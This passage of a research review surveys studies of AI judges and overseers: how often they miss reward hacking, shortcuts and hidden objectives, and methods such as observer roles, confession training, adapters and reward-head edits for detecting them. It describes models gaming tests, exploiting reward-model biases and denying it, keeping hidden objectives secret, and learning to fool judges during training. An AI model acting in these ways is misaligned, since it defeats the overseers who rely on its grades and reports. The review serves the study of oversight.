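The first task was to merge intervals that overlap or touch. The winning program also merged intervals one unit apart, turning (1, 2) and (3, 4) into (1, 4). Opus 4.8, the more expensive judge, found the line responsible and described what it did, but called it correct handling of touching intervals and gave the program a perfect score. Opus 4.8's own attempts at the task contained variants of the same misconception. The cheaper Haiku 4.5 solved the task every time and was rarely fooled as a judge.

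On the second task, commit-first judging made things worse because the judge's own parser accepted malformed durations. By the end of one run, the programs passed 66.7% of the hidden tests, the same as the judge's solution, while the evaluator's score was 0.99.

The demonstration is vivid but rests on very little data. Gozel used four small Python tasks, and on two of them the generator wrote correct code from the start, so the judge had no errors to miss. Gozel did not repeat the runs with the cheaper judge. The difference between one and three correct attempts is also weak evidence about ability, because with four correct attempts out of six, a split that uneven would arise by chance 40% of the time. Commit-first judging may have been lucky on the interval task, because a judge that is right one time in three will usually commit to a wrong solution. Gozel is also founding a company that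 assesses automated evaluators.

### Shortcuts beyond the judge's reach

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) studied shortcuts in solutions to hard science problems, meaning that the solver guessed, searched for or recalled the right answer without the derivation the problem is meant to test. Such shortcuts are closer to misbehavior than wrong answers are. Experts with doctorates labeled 300 solutions, and a panel of three leading models then judged them. The panel missed 39% of the shortcuts the experts had identified and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. It caught 76% of shortcuts in mathematics, 58% in physics and 44% in chemistry.

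Ren and colleagues argue that judges miss shortcuts on problems they can't solve themselves, because catching a shortcut can require redoing the work. One solution included the claim that an exhaustive check had shown a number to be prime. An early version of the automated judge accepted this claim, but an expert did the arithmetic and found that the number equals $23^2 \times 1867$.

The examples support this explanation better than the comparison between subjects does, because the kinds of shortcut also differ by subject. The best solver, Qwen3.7-Max, was not the best judge. It answered 45.6% of the study's problems correctly, compared with 42.0% for Claude Opus 4.7, but when it replaced Claude on the panel, agreement with the experts fell from 0.547 to 0.439 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was slightly higher (0.464) when Claude was replaced by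 DeepSeek-V3.2, which answered only 15.5% of the problems correctly.

Checking each step for errors cannot replace judging the overall method. The paper's example is bisection, which finds a root by repeatedly halving an interval. Suppose a problem is meant to test whether a model can derive the positive root of $x^2-2x-1=0$. The expression is −1 at $x=2$ and 2 at $x=3$, so a root lies between them. It is 0.25 at $x=2.5$, so the root lies between 2 and 2.5. Further halving gives 2.41421, which the solver recognizes as $1+\sqrt2$. Every step is correct, so a step checker has nothing to flag, but the solver never derived the root by completing the square to get $(x-1)^2=2$. The same steps would be legitimate if the problem had asked for a numerical approximation.

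Ren and colleagues used a step checker to detect shortcuts and found a precision of only about 42%. The checker passed 14.7% of the 109 shortcuts, but the larger problem was that it flagged 53.0% of the 117 clean solutions, usually for small slips. These counts imply a precision of about 60%, while the reported 42% would be right if about 31% of solutions were shortcuts. In either case, many of the flags came from honest errors, as they would for an overseer that flagged tampering whenever it found a bug. Undetected bisections can't explain the low precision, because missing a shortcut with no false step lowers recall instead.

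### Knowledge and safety judgments

The idea that good solvers make good judges is harder to apply to safety judgments, which depend on a policy as well as on facts. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges and compared the general-purpose ones' accuracy with their scores on standard benchmarks. Scores for general and multilingual knowledge correlated with safety-judging accuracy, with an average correlation of 0.62 on a set of multilingual prompts and 0.68 on prompts containing recent slang and events. But they found no consistent predictor across their three datasets, and instruction-following scores did not correlate significantly with accuracy on any of them.

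The two correlations rest on at most ten models. With ten models, a correlation of 0.62 has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.02 to 0.90. There were also clear exceptions. For example, the small multilingual model Tiny Aya scored highest on a Korean knowledge test but was the worst judge of Korean prompts.

Two experiments in the study help explain why knowledge isn't enough. Explaining an unfamiliar term to the judges raised their average F1 on the slang dataset by 0.06, so missing knowledge causes some errors. But when the researchers changed the safety policy in the prompt, the judges changed only about 5% of their verdicts on the multilingual prompts, although the new policies required changing more than 15%. Replacing "safe" and "unsafe" with "category 1" and "category 2" more than doubled the judges' response to the new policies. The judges could follow unfamiliar rules better than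 they did, but the word "unsafe" seems to have kept them using the definition from their training.

### Why the correlation doesn't show that task training causes detection

Models that differ in solving ability usually differ in other ways too. A larger model can store more facts and follow longer arguments. Broader training data may include both worked solutions and corrections of mistakes. Post-training (the fine-tuning after pretraining) can teach a model to check its work. Each of these could improve solving and judging separately.

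For example, suppose general ability $g$ varies across models with variance 1, and

$$\text{solving} = g + u, \qquad \text{judging} = g + v,$$

where $u$ and $v$ are independent and have variance 0.25. The correlation between solving and judging is $1/1.25 = 0.8$. If training on the task raises only $u$, however, the model gets better at solving and no better at judging. A developer choosing among existing models could still reasonably expect a better solver to be a better judge. The mistake would be to expect the same gain from giving one model more task training.

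The 12 models that Sun and colleagues compared provide much less than 12 independent tests, because they come in two sizes and eight are fine-tuned judges built on related base models. Within one family of image classifiers, accuracy correlated closely with the detection of new classes, but this evidence has the same weakness because those networks also differed in size.

Sun and colleagues ran an experiment that separates the two explanations. They told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to solve each problem before judging the answers, and used reinforcement learning to train versions with different rewards.

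| Reward during training | Judging accuracy | Solve-to-judge gap |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 56.7% | 37.3% |
| Correct solution only | 53.4% | 44.5% |
| Correct verdict only | 62.5% | 30.4% |
| Both | 65.5% | 21.1% |

Solving and judging were strongly correlated across the models, but rewarding solutions alone made judging worse. This result would be stronger evidence if the ablation results also included how much solving improved. Adding the solution reward to the verdict reward improved judging by 3 points. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, solver training improved judging at some model sizes but not others.

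### Whether task skill is necessary

One way to reconcile these findings is that task skill is necessary for detecting some misbehavior but not sufficient. There is good evidence that it is not sufficient, since models misjudge many problems they can solve and can fail to apply a safety policy that is in their prompt.

The evidence that a judge needs solving skill is more mixed. On GPQA, accuracy on problems the judge had not solved was roughly at chance, as it would be if judging a problem required being able to solve it. But on MATH, both models in the first table correctly judged about 68% of the problems they had not solved. A judge can reject a solution that contradicts itself without knowing the right answer. Outside information can also make up for missing skill, as the correct answers did in Sun and colleagues' tests.

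It is more accurate to say that the overseer needs only the fact or calculation that distinguishes the misbehavior from good work. For the interval program, this was the fact that (1, 2) and (3, 4) don't touch, and for the supposed prime, it was a factorization. An overseer that couldn't have fixed a bug may still notice that the agent deleted the test for it, because the list of changed files shows the deletion. If the agent instead rewrites the test so that it looks reasonable but no longer exposes the bug, the overseer has to understand what the code should do.

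## Adding detection while holding the original task fixed

When training on the task doesn't teach a model to detect enough misbehavior, a developer can add detection to the finished model and try to keep everything else the same. Some designs let the shared weights change but penalize drift from the model's original behavior. Others freeze the original weights and train only a small added part. In most studies of language models that report on themselves, the original task is ordinary assistant work, not grading.

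### An observer that shares the assistant's weights

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* gave Qwen3.6-27B a second role called the observer. A developer can ask the observer a question at any point in the assistant's conversation with a user. The question and the reply stay out of the assistant's context, so asking doesn't change what the assistant does next. Because the two roles share weights, the observer has access to the internal computations that produced the assistant's response.

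Supervised training used equal numbers of behavior-prediction and hidden-trait examples, 49,900 in all. In behavior prediction, the observer saw only a user's prompt and answered a question about the assistant's upcoming reply, such as what phrase it would begin with. The researchers sampled five replies from the assistant and had another model write questions and answers that fit at least four of them. For the hidden-trait examples, they told the assistant to adopt a trait, such as the tone of a disappointed museum educator. The observer saw the conversation without that instruction and had to explain the assistant's reply.

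A later stage used reinforcement learning to teach the observer to reason before answering. In one exercise, it predicted how often the assistant would show some behavior if the prompt were different. For a predicted rate $p$ and a measured rate $y$, the reward was $1-(p-y)^2$. If the measured rate was 20%, a prediction of 30% earned 0.99 and a prediction of 90% earned 0.51. In the other exercise, the observer had to distinguish the description of the assistant's reply from descriptions of other models' replies.

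To limit changes to the assistant, the researchers interleaved this training with on-policy distillation. The current model writes replies to ordinary prompts, and training pushes its word probabilities toward those of the original model. A common loss for this purpose is

$$L_{\text{distill}} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right],$$

where $\pi$ is the current assistant and $\pi_0$ the original. Suppose the original chooses between two words with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and observer training shifts these to 0.9 and 0.1. The loss is then $0.9\log 1.5 + 0.1\log 0.25 = 0.23$. It would be zero if nothing had changed.

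Distillation replaces the task loss in joint training and needs no labeled task data, but it only partly protects the original task. At the start of training, the model is identical to the original it is distilled from, so the distillation loss is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. The loss therefore can't prevent a harmful first step and can only pull the model back afterward. It also acts directly only on the kinds of prompts the developer includes in the distillation data.

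### What distillation preserved

The researchers compared the assistant's benchmark scores before and after observer training:

| Benchmark | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (college-level questions) | 66.8% → 64.1% | 86.0% → 86.2% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 77.3% → 82.8% | 87.4% → 85.9% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 76.7% → 73.3% | 90.0% → 93.3% |
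| AIME 2026 | 76.7% → 76.7% | 93.3% → 93.3% |
| IFEval, all instructions in a prompt followed | 85.1% → 85.4% | 85.3% → 84.6% |
| IFEval, single instructions followed | 90.2% → 90.4% | 89.5% → 94.5% |

They conclude that the assistant kept its capabilities, and most of the changes are small enough to be due to chance. Each AIME has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. The 2.7-point drop on MMLU-Pro without reasoning may be real. The full benchmark has about 12,000 questions, and if the researchers used all of them, chance would rarely produce a drop that large.

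The table has no column for a model trained without distillation, so it doesn't show how much distillation contributed. It also includes no test of judging other models' answers, so a developer who adds an observer to a reward model or judge would need to measure grading accuracy separately.

Distillation seems to have preserved the assistant's accuracy better than its style. When the researchers sampled new replies to 120 prompts from the observer's training data, the median length had fallen from 178 to 140 words on behavior-prediction prompts and from 462 to 314 on hidden-trait prompts. Only 70% of the behavior-prediction answers and 34% of the hidden-trait answers still described the assistant correctly. The drift is smaller than the 34% suggests, because each hidden-trait answer describes one particular reply and might not fit another reply even from the original assistant.

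The assistant's conduct changed little, and mostly for the better. In 4,157 matched cases where a user mentioned a harmful purpose, the number in which the assistant consistently gave an answer it didn't believe fell from 46 to 37. Reward hacking fell from 3.3% to 0.9% on one set of coding tasks with impossible tests and from 9.1% to 6.9% on another, though the second drop could be due to chance.

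### Which part of the training helped detection

The researchers tested detection on five kinds of behavior that did not appear as tasks in the observer's training: sycophancy about moral dilemmas, lies under harmful pressure, reward hacking in code, false claims to be human or to have run code, and value leakage. Value leakage occurs when an irrelevant consequence, such as a donation to a good cause, shifts the assistant's numerical estimate. The table gives the mean AUROC over the five tests.

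| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Similar training in the assistant's own role | 0.877 |
| Honesty training | 0.864 |
| Outside model reading the transcript (GLM-5.3) | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle (a model trained to interpret internal states) | 0.796 |
| Asking the original assistant | 0.776 |
| Larger outside models trained on the observer's data | 0.684 and 0.647 |

The difference between the top two rows is meant to isolate the effect of a separate role. Training the assistant to describe itself in the first person gave most of the benefit, and moving the answers to an observer added 0.030. The comparison doesn't fully isolate that effect, because the two versions also had different reinforcement learning, and only the observer's included distillation.

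The comparison with honesty training tests whether questions about the assistant's own behavior teach more than general examples of honest conduct. Adding a prompt that asks for complete honesty raised the honesty-trained model's mean to 0.884. With that prompt, it scored 0.767 on value leakage, against the observer's 0.890, but averaged 0.913 on the other four tests, slightly above the observer's 0.912. The observer's advantage over this stronger baseline therefore comes entirely from value leakage, where the model predicts how an estimate would shift if the prompt changed. That task is close to what the observer practiced in training.

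The outside models are meant to show the value of sharing weights. Inkling-Small and Nemotron 3 Super trained on the same examples, with the same correct answers about Qwen, but could not use Qwen's internal computations. Both did far worse than the observer. (The paper's text gives 0.684 for Inkling-Small, but its appendix lists at most 0.663.) Lack of access to those computations can't explain the whole gap, though. On false claims to be human or to have run code, the outside models scored between 0.52 and 0.63, while GLM-5.3 scored 0.995 from the transcript alone. The evidence was plainly visible in the transcript, so something else about the outside models' training or answer format must have gone wrong.

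Sycophancy is a better test of access because the assistant's reply may be only "Yes" or "No", which reveals little about whether the user's opinion changed it. The observer scored 0.863, the trained outside models scored at most 0.632, and GLM-5.3 scored 0.697 on a 400-case version. The shared weights let the observer estimate what the assistant would have answered if the user had expressed no opinion. It can do this without insight into the assistant's motives, and the researchers leave open whether it introspects or only models the assistant's behavior well.

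### Detection without misbehavior labels

The observer did not train on labeled examples of the five test behaviors, but it did train on related material. The hidden traits in its training data included intentional dishonesty, and the questions about them covered truthfulness, harm and manipulation. In an ablation, supervised training on hidden traits alone gave a mean AUROC of 0.890, behavior prediction alone gave 0.878, and an equal mix gave 0.907.

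Behavior prediction contains few, if any, judgments of misconduct, so the 0.878 score is the better evidence that detection can appear without misbehavior labels. Asking the original assistant scored 0.776. However, the sycophancy and value-leakage tests favor a model trained to predict behavior, because both depend on how the assistant's answer would differ under another prompt. Predicting behavior well is also not enough to detect misbehavior well. The activation oracle was better than the observer at predicting features of the assistant's next reply (71% against 63%) but worse at detecting misbehavior.

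The observer's score on reward hacking, 0.985, is based on 40 cases. The researchers took 20 coding runs in which the agent gamed an impossible test, and from each they chose the first cheating action and the last safe action before any sign of intent to cheat. The observer correctly ranked about 394 of the 400 possible pairs of one cheating action and one safe action. The prompted honesty-trained model scored 0.965, or about 386 pairs. The difference is too small to establish which is better. The test also leaves out the ambiguous actions between the two chosen from each run, and any hack that GPT-5.5 missed when it labeled the runs.

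The observer did worse when it reasoned before answering. All the scores above come from the probabilities a model assigns to each possible answer when it must answer immediately. When the observer reasoned first and then gave a probability, it scored 0.719 before reinforcement learning and 0.823 afterward, about the same as GLM-5.3 at 0.822. The researchers suspect that stated percentages are too coarse. For example, an observer might give 20% for both a lie and an honest answer when its underlying probabilities are 0.21 and 0.18. But GLM-5.3's score barely fell with the same change of format, from 0.828 to 0.822, so coarse percentages probably aren't the whole explanation.

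Observer training also made the assistant easier for other methods to monitor. The researchers generated new test cases from the trained assistant and asked it directly about its behavior. The AUROC of its answers rose from 0.776 to 0.892, close to the observer's 0.899 on the same cases. GLM-5.3, an outside reader, improved only from 0.828 to 0.848. Since GLM-5.3 gained so little, most likely some of the observer's skill carried over to the assistant's own role. This is positive transfer, but it also confirms that the assistant did not stay fixed.

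### Confession and self-report training

Other researchers train the assistant to report on itself directly. Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI introduced confession training in 2025, in which the model answers as usual and then writes a separate confession. Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) explain in *Split Personality Training* that the reward for an honest confession is separate from the reward for the answer, and that the method missed few cases of misbehavior.

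The answer and the confession need separate rewards. If a successful hack earns a reward of 1 and admitting it cancels that reward, a model earns more by denying the hack. With separate rewards, an honest admission earns the full confession reward without reducing the reward for the answer. This removes the incentive to lie, but the same weights still produce both outputs, so training on confessions could reduce task performance, as Dietz and colleagues point out.

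Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, measured such side effects for a method they call self-report fine-tuning. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations in which the assistant answers a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then says truthfully whether the answer was right. They tested it on much harder tasks, lasting 20 to 150 turns, in which a system prompt gave the agent an objective, such as sharing a user's location with an outsider, and told it to keep that objective secret. They then asked the agent whether it had a hidden objective.

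| | Original GPT-4.1 | Self-report training | Trained model as auditor only |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 for detecting a hidden objective | 0 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Agent follows the system over a conflicting user request | 72% | 61% | 72% |

In the last column, the original GPT-4.1 does the task and the trained model answers the questions afterward, so the training can't change the agent's behavior. This setup lowers F1 by 0.08 and makes the auditor easier to mislead with an innocent cover story.

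Training caused no significant change on GPQA, AIME 2025 or Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The trained model tended to answer briefly without showing its reasoning, which lowered its scores until the researchers asked it to reason step by step. The clearer harm was the 11-point drop in following system instructions over conflicting user requests.

The model's weaker obedience to system instructions is hard to separate from the improvement in detection. A system instruction told the agent not to reveal its hidden objective, so a model that follows system instructions less closely will also confess more readily. An ablation traced the drop in obedience to the part of the training data in which the model learns to give false answers. Training only on the admissions avoided this drop, but detection then fell sharply on two of the four tasks and the model revealed no details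 of its hidden objectives. Li and colleagues think the weaker obedience contributes to the improved detection but is probably not the main cause.

The F1 of 0.98 also measures detection of hidden objectives, which is narrower than detection of misconduct. A case counted as positive if the agent had received a hidden objective, whether or not it carried it out, and completion rates ranged from 45% to 100%. The objective was always in the model's context, so the training made the model more willing to disclose what it could already read, and the model didn't have to infer from a list of actions that something was wrong. When the question was about harm instead of hidden objectives, F1 was only 0.32 or 0.55, depending on the wording.

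### Adapters that stay off during the task

Dietz and colleagues train the reviewer as an adapter, a small set of extra weights that a developer can switch on and off. The adapter is off while the model answers, so the answer is exactly what the original model would have written. The developer then switches it on and asks for a review that ends in a pass or fail verdict.

They tested this on a version of Llama-3.3-70B that Anthropic's researchers had designed as an auditing exercise. It had been trained to exploit fictional biases in a reward model, such as a preference for responses that mention country populations, and to deny doing so.

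| Reviewer | Exploits flagged | Clean responses passed |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting model, no adapter | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary Llama-3.3-70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| Adapter on for the whole conversation during review | 96.6% | 95.3% |
| Adapter on only for the review itself | 78.0% | 91.5% |

In the third row, the network processes the finished conversation again with the adapter on. The version in the last row takes less compute because it reuses the exact internal states that produced the answer. Its lower accuracy suggests that the adapter needs to change how the network processes the conversation, not just what it generates afterward.

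Ordinary Llama lacked both the exploiting model's internal knowledge and the adapter's training in writing reviews, so comparing the two models can't separate the effects of these differences. A fairer control would give ordinary Llama the same adapter training. The written reviews are better evidence of internal knowledge because they often named the fictional biases, although none of the adapter's training examples contained them.

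The adapter also detected kinds of misbehavior that were missing from its training. A version trained without any topics related to reward hacking still flagged 96.3% of exploits and passed 95.6% of clean responses. The main exception was fabricated statistics, which adapters detected poorly unless they had trained on them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may invent a number without representing it internally as false, which would leave the adapter nothing to report.

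Adapters can also describe what a model learned in fine-tuning, instead of judging one response. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains a single adapter on many models with known behaviors so that it can describe the behavior of a new model. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) tested that method on seven hidden behaviors in versions of Qwen3-14B. The share of correct reports ranged from 0.00 to 1.00 across behaviors, and where the method failed, it confidently described the wrong behavior more than 95% of the time.

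Their alternative trains a new adapter for each model on that model's fine-tuning data, and it detected all seven behaviors. Freezing the model under audit was necessary for detection as well as for protecting the task. When Kutsyk and Zieliński let the fine-tuned weights change while the adapter learned, the reports collapsed.

### Information that a reward model's score leaves out

A finished reward model can also support a detector without retraining. Most reward models turn an internal state $h$, a list of thousands of numbers, into a single score $r = w\cdot h$, where $w$ is the reward head. Two answers get the same score if their states differ only in directions perpendicular to $w$. For example, if $w = (1, 0)$, a genuine answer with state $(0.9, 0.8)$ and an exploit with state $(0.9, -0.5)$ both score 0.9, but a detector that reads the second number can tell them apart.

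The detector that Beigi and colleagues trained works this way, estimating from a frozen reward model's final internal state the probability that an answer is genuine. The reward model's rankings can't change, because its weights don't. A second head trained from the start would give a similar pair of outputs without that guarantee. They compared average scores on 500 genuine answers and 500 exploits:

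| Score | Genuine answers | Exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4, reading the text | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| Detector, reading the reward model's states | 0.89 | 0.21 |

The rewards are nearly equal because the researchers kept only answers with rewards above 0.85. The detector's result is more informative because it shows that the reward model's states contain enough information to separate exploits from genuine answers with nearly the same reward.

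The detector's performance doesn't show that the reward model had learned to recognize exploits. GPT-4's scores indicate that the text itself contains evidence of the exploit, and almost any good representation of the text would preserve some of that evidence. The detector was also trained on these exploits, while GPT-4 was not. Training the same detector on the states of an ordinary language model would show whether preference training had made the exploits easier to detect.

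The detector's performance depended heavily on its labels. On the same internal states, its average AUROC was 0.58 with randomly chosen negative examples and 0.82 with examples selected because they earned suspiciously high rewards.

Detection also depended on the test set. At the settings the researchers chose for sycophancy, the detector had a false alarm rate of 6.8% and a miss rate of 8.6%. Every exploit it flagged must rank above every genuine answer it passed, so the AUROC on those cases is at least $0.914 \times 0.932 = 0.85$. The same calculation gives at least 0.89 for both needlessly long answers and gaming code tests. All three lower bounds are above the average AUROC of 0.82 on the study's broader test, so the error rates probably come from easier cases.

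### Editing the reward head

A detector leaves the faulty score in place, whereas *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) changes the score by editing only $w$. The paper also introduces RewardHackBench, which has 1,203 pairs that each contain a good answer and a worse one designed to look equally good. The worse answers may cite fake authority, leave out a necessary caveat or hide an error under polished writing. About two thirds of the pairs concern law, policy and compliance.

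Eight reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters preferred the good answer in 68% to 84% of the test pairs. Some had severe weaknesses that don't show in these averages. For example, one 3-billion-parameter model chose the good answer only 21% of the time when the worse answer left out caveats.

For each model, Liu and colleagues picked the three or four kinds of professional pairs on which it did worst. Within each kind, they took the training pairs that fooled the model and averaged the change in internal state from the good answer to the bad one. These averages give a set of "hacking directions". If $P$ projects onto the space they span, the edited head is

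$$w' = w - \alpha P w.$$

A two-dimensional example shows what the strength $\alpha$ does. Let the head be $w = (1, 1)$, with a good answer's state at $(1, 0)$ and a bad one's at $(0.4, 0.8)$. The bad answer scores 1.2 and the good one 1.0. The hacking direction is the bad state minus the good one, $(-0.6, 0.8)$. With $\alpha = 1$, the edit removes this direction from the score, and the answers tie. With $\alpha = 1.25$, the new head is $(1.15, 0.8)$, and the good answer scores 1.15 to the bad one's 1.10. In general, the edit multiplies the bad answer's advantage along a hacking direction by $1 - \alpha$.

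Liu and colleagues chose values of $\alpha$ between 1.10 and 2.50. Because these values are all above 1, the edited heads penalize the hacking directions instead of ignoring them. The failure therefore differs somewhat from the one in Beigi and colleagues' test, where the score did not reflect a difference that the network represented. In Liu and colleagues' case, the original head used the difference but gave it the wrong sign.

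The researchers report an average gain of 21.1 points on the kinds of pairs they targeted, but their results for individual models average about 24. Fine-tuning on similar data helped less. It changed several models by only one or two points, so a higher learning rate or longer training might have narrowed the gap.

The edit had mixed effects on other answers. The paper's text describes improvement on untargeted pairs for all eight models, but its table shows small declines for three and an average gain of about one point. Removing one set of exploits therefore did little against the rest. Seven of the eight models improved on the hard part of RM-Bench, a general test of reward models, but this isn't a fully independent check on task performance because the researchers also used RM-Bench to choose $\alpha$. The averages also obscure some losses, such as a fall from 36% to 29% in mathematics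 for the 3-billion-parameter model that had trouble with missing caveats.

Even where the edit works, it improves the grade without flagging exploits, so a developer who must identify them still needs a separate detector.

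## Using the overseer's verdict to train another model

A detection objective can raise an overseer's score on a fixed test set and still do little good in training, because training on the overseer's verdicts favors exploits the overseer misses. Suppose an overseer flags 99% of exploits at first, and each round of training doubles the ratio of unflagged to flagged exploits. After seven rounds the ratio goes from 1:99 to 128:99, and the overseer flags only 44% of exploits. After ten rounds it flags 9%. The unchanged overseer would still catch 99% of the exploits in the original test set.

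### Correct verdicts for the wrong reasons

A judge that compares two answers has only two possible verdicts, so it can often be right without finding what is wrong with the worse answer. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, propose a measure of this called Rationale Consistency, which is the share of human experts' reasons that the judge also gives. They started from preference data in which experts had explained their choices, and used GPT-5 to split each explanation into separate, specific reasons. The judge lists its five main reasons before its verdict, and another language model matches the two lists. If the judge's list matches $m_k$ of the $n_k$ human reasons in example $k$, then over $N$ examples

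$$\text{Rationale Consistency} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{m_k}{n_k}.$$

Each of the judge's reasons can match at most one human reason, so a single broad remark can't count several times.

In one example, a user asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. The experts preferred the second of two responses and gave four reasons, including that the first response broke the limit and left out the product's name. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini also chose the second response. o3 gave three of the four reasons, for a score of 0.75. o3-mini gave none of them, and credited the second response for its "Under 100 Characters" label without checking the lengths. Across the benchmark, the two models had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's consistency was almost 50% lower. The best of the 19 models tested scored only around 0.4.

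A low score doesn't prove that a judge's reasons are wrong, because the judge may have noticed a real flaw that the experts left out. The judge's written reasons may also differ from what produced its verdict. Wang and colleagues call the problem deceptive alignment, but the measure can't show an intent to deceive. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) also found that models often pick the right answer from a pair but give a flawed critique. In mathematics, it rarely found correct answers with invalid reasoning, because a bad derivation seldom produces the right number.

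Wang and colleagues then trained judges with a reward that depends on both the verdict and the reasons:

$$R = R_{\text{verdict}} \times R_{\text{reasons}}.$$

$R_{\text{verdict}}$ is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. A judge that gives the wrong verdict gets no reward, even if its reasons are good. $R_{\text{reasons}}$ is average precision, which is higher when the reasons that match the experts' come early in the judge's list. If the experts gave four reasons and the judge's first and third reasons match, it is $(1/1 + 2/3)/4 = 0.42$. If only the fourth and fifth match, it is $(1/4 + 2/5)/4 = 0.16$.

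| Judge | Training reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict only | 83.6% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict × reasons | 86.7% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict only | 84.9% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict × reasons | 87.1% | 82.0% |

The reward for reasons is an auxiliary objective here, and it improved the judge's verdicts. It also gave the judge extra human information about every example, so part of the gain may come from richer labels. Rewarding the reasons alone failed because the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its reasons.

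Judges trained with the verdict-only reward and the combined reward earned nearly the same reward for their verdicts during training, so verdict accuracy on the training data didn't show that their reasons differed. Verdict-only training lowered Rationale Consistency from 0.25 to 0.21, while the combined reward raised it to 0.37. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62% under verdict-only training and fell to almost zero under the combined reward.

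Wang and colleagues also used the two 30-billion-parameter judges to train a language model. On the creative-writing half of Arena Hard v2, a benchmark of difficult requests, the model trained with the combined-reward judge scored 69.1%, compared with 62.0% for the model trained with the verdict-only judge and 41.1% before either kind of training. On the other half, the two trained models scored 21.2% and 19.1% respectively, with overlapping margins of error. Arena Hard has a serious weakness as evidence for the apparently large creative-writing gain, because another language model does the scoring.

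### Judges that reason before scoring

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge that reasons in writing gives a better reward than one that outputs a score directly. A stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, served as the reference for what counts as a good answer. The study trained smaller Qwen3 judges on about 164,000 examples that the reference had scored from 0 to 9, then used the judges to supply the reward for training three other language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Because the same reference labeled the judges' training data and scored the final models, a gap between a judge's score and the reference's score must come from the judge.

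The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the reference's written reasoning (distillation) and were then trained with reinforcement learning. In the table, agreement with the reference on fixed examples is measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance level and 100 is perfect.

| Judge | Agreement on fixed examples | Reference's scores for the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
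| 14 billion, no reasoning, with scoring guidelines from the reference | 89.7 | Stayed low despite high rewards from the judge |
| 8 billion, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Stayed low despite high rewards from the judge |
| 4 billion, reasoning, with distillation | 85.9 | High |
| 8 billion, reasoning, with distillation | 89.3 | High |

Agreement on fixed examples predicted training results poorly. The third and fourth judges had almost the same agreement, but training with them gave very different results. The second judge had the highest agreement of the five and still failed. Larger judges without reasoning delayed the failure but did not prevent it. Among the distilled 8-billion-parameter judges, those that had learned from longer reasoning produced models that scored higher.

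Trained models can learn to get high scores from a judge without doing the task well, and the high-scoring models in this experiment did so. One of them, a version of Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.6% on the creative-writing half of Arena Hard, where a different model, GPT-4.1, was the judge. Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2%. The distilled judges' success therefore shows that they copied the reference closely, perhaps including its blind spots, but it is little evidence of whether the answers were good. For the same reason, human readers need to check Wang and colleagues' creative-writing gain on the same benchmark.

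### The judge's ability and its lead over the trained model

If a fixed judge fails during training, it may be too weak in absolute terms, or it may not be capable enough relative to the model it supervises. In the second case, a developer will need to replace a judge that works today as the trained model improves.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate these explanations by pairing two small solvers with judges of several sizes from four model families, for 12 combinations in all. The solvers had 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and trained on grade-school mathematics. The judges saw a problem and a solution without the correct answer, and their probability of "Yes, correct" set the reward. Wang fixed each judge's cut-off so that it accepted 80% of correct solutions at the start, then tracked the share of wrong solutions it accepted, $F$. With $F_0$ the starting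 share, the fooled fraction is

$$\frac{F - F_0}{1 - F_0}.$$

A judge that accepted 20% of wrong solutions at first and 60% later has a fooled fraction of $0.4/0.8 = 0.5$.

A judge's lead is the log-odds of its AUROC minus the log-odds of the solver's accuracy. Before training any solver with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge, Wang chose two comparisons in which the weaker judge had the larger lead.

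| Solver and judge (all Qwen2.5) | Judge's AUROC | Lead | Steps until half fooled | Fooled fraction, steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion, 3 billion | 0.844 | 2.40 | 26 | 0.82 |
| 1.5 billion, 7 billion | 0.873 | 1.49 | 90 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 billion, 1.5 billion | 0.740 | 1.76 | 19 | 0.98 |
| 1.5 billion, 3 billion | 0.808 | 0.99 | 37 | 0.65 |

In both comparisons, the weaker judge failed sooner and more completely, despite its larger lead. Over all 12 combinations, the late fooled fraction had a correlation of −0.69 with the judge's AUROC (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14) and −0.30 with the lead (−0.80 to 0.34). These correlations favor the judge's ability over its lead as the explanation. But Wang notes that 12 combinations are too few to separate the two explanations formally, and the only judge smaller than its solver was about as good at solving the problems. The experiment therefore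 provides little evidence about supervising a more capable model.

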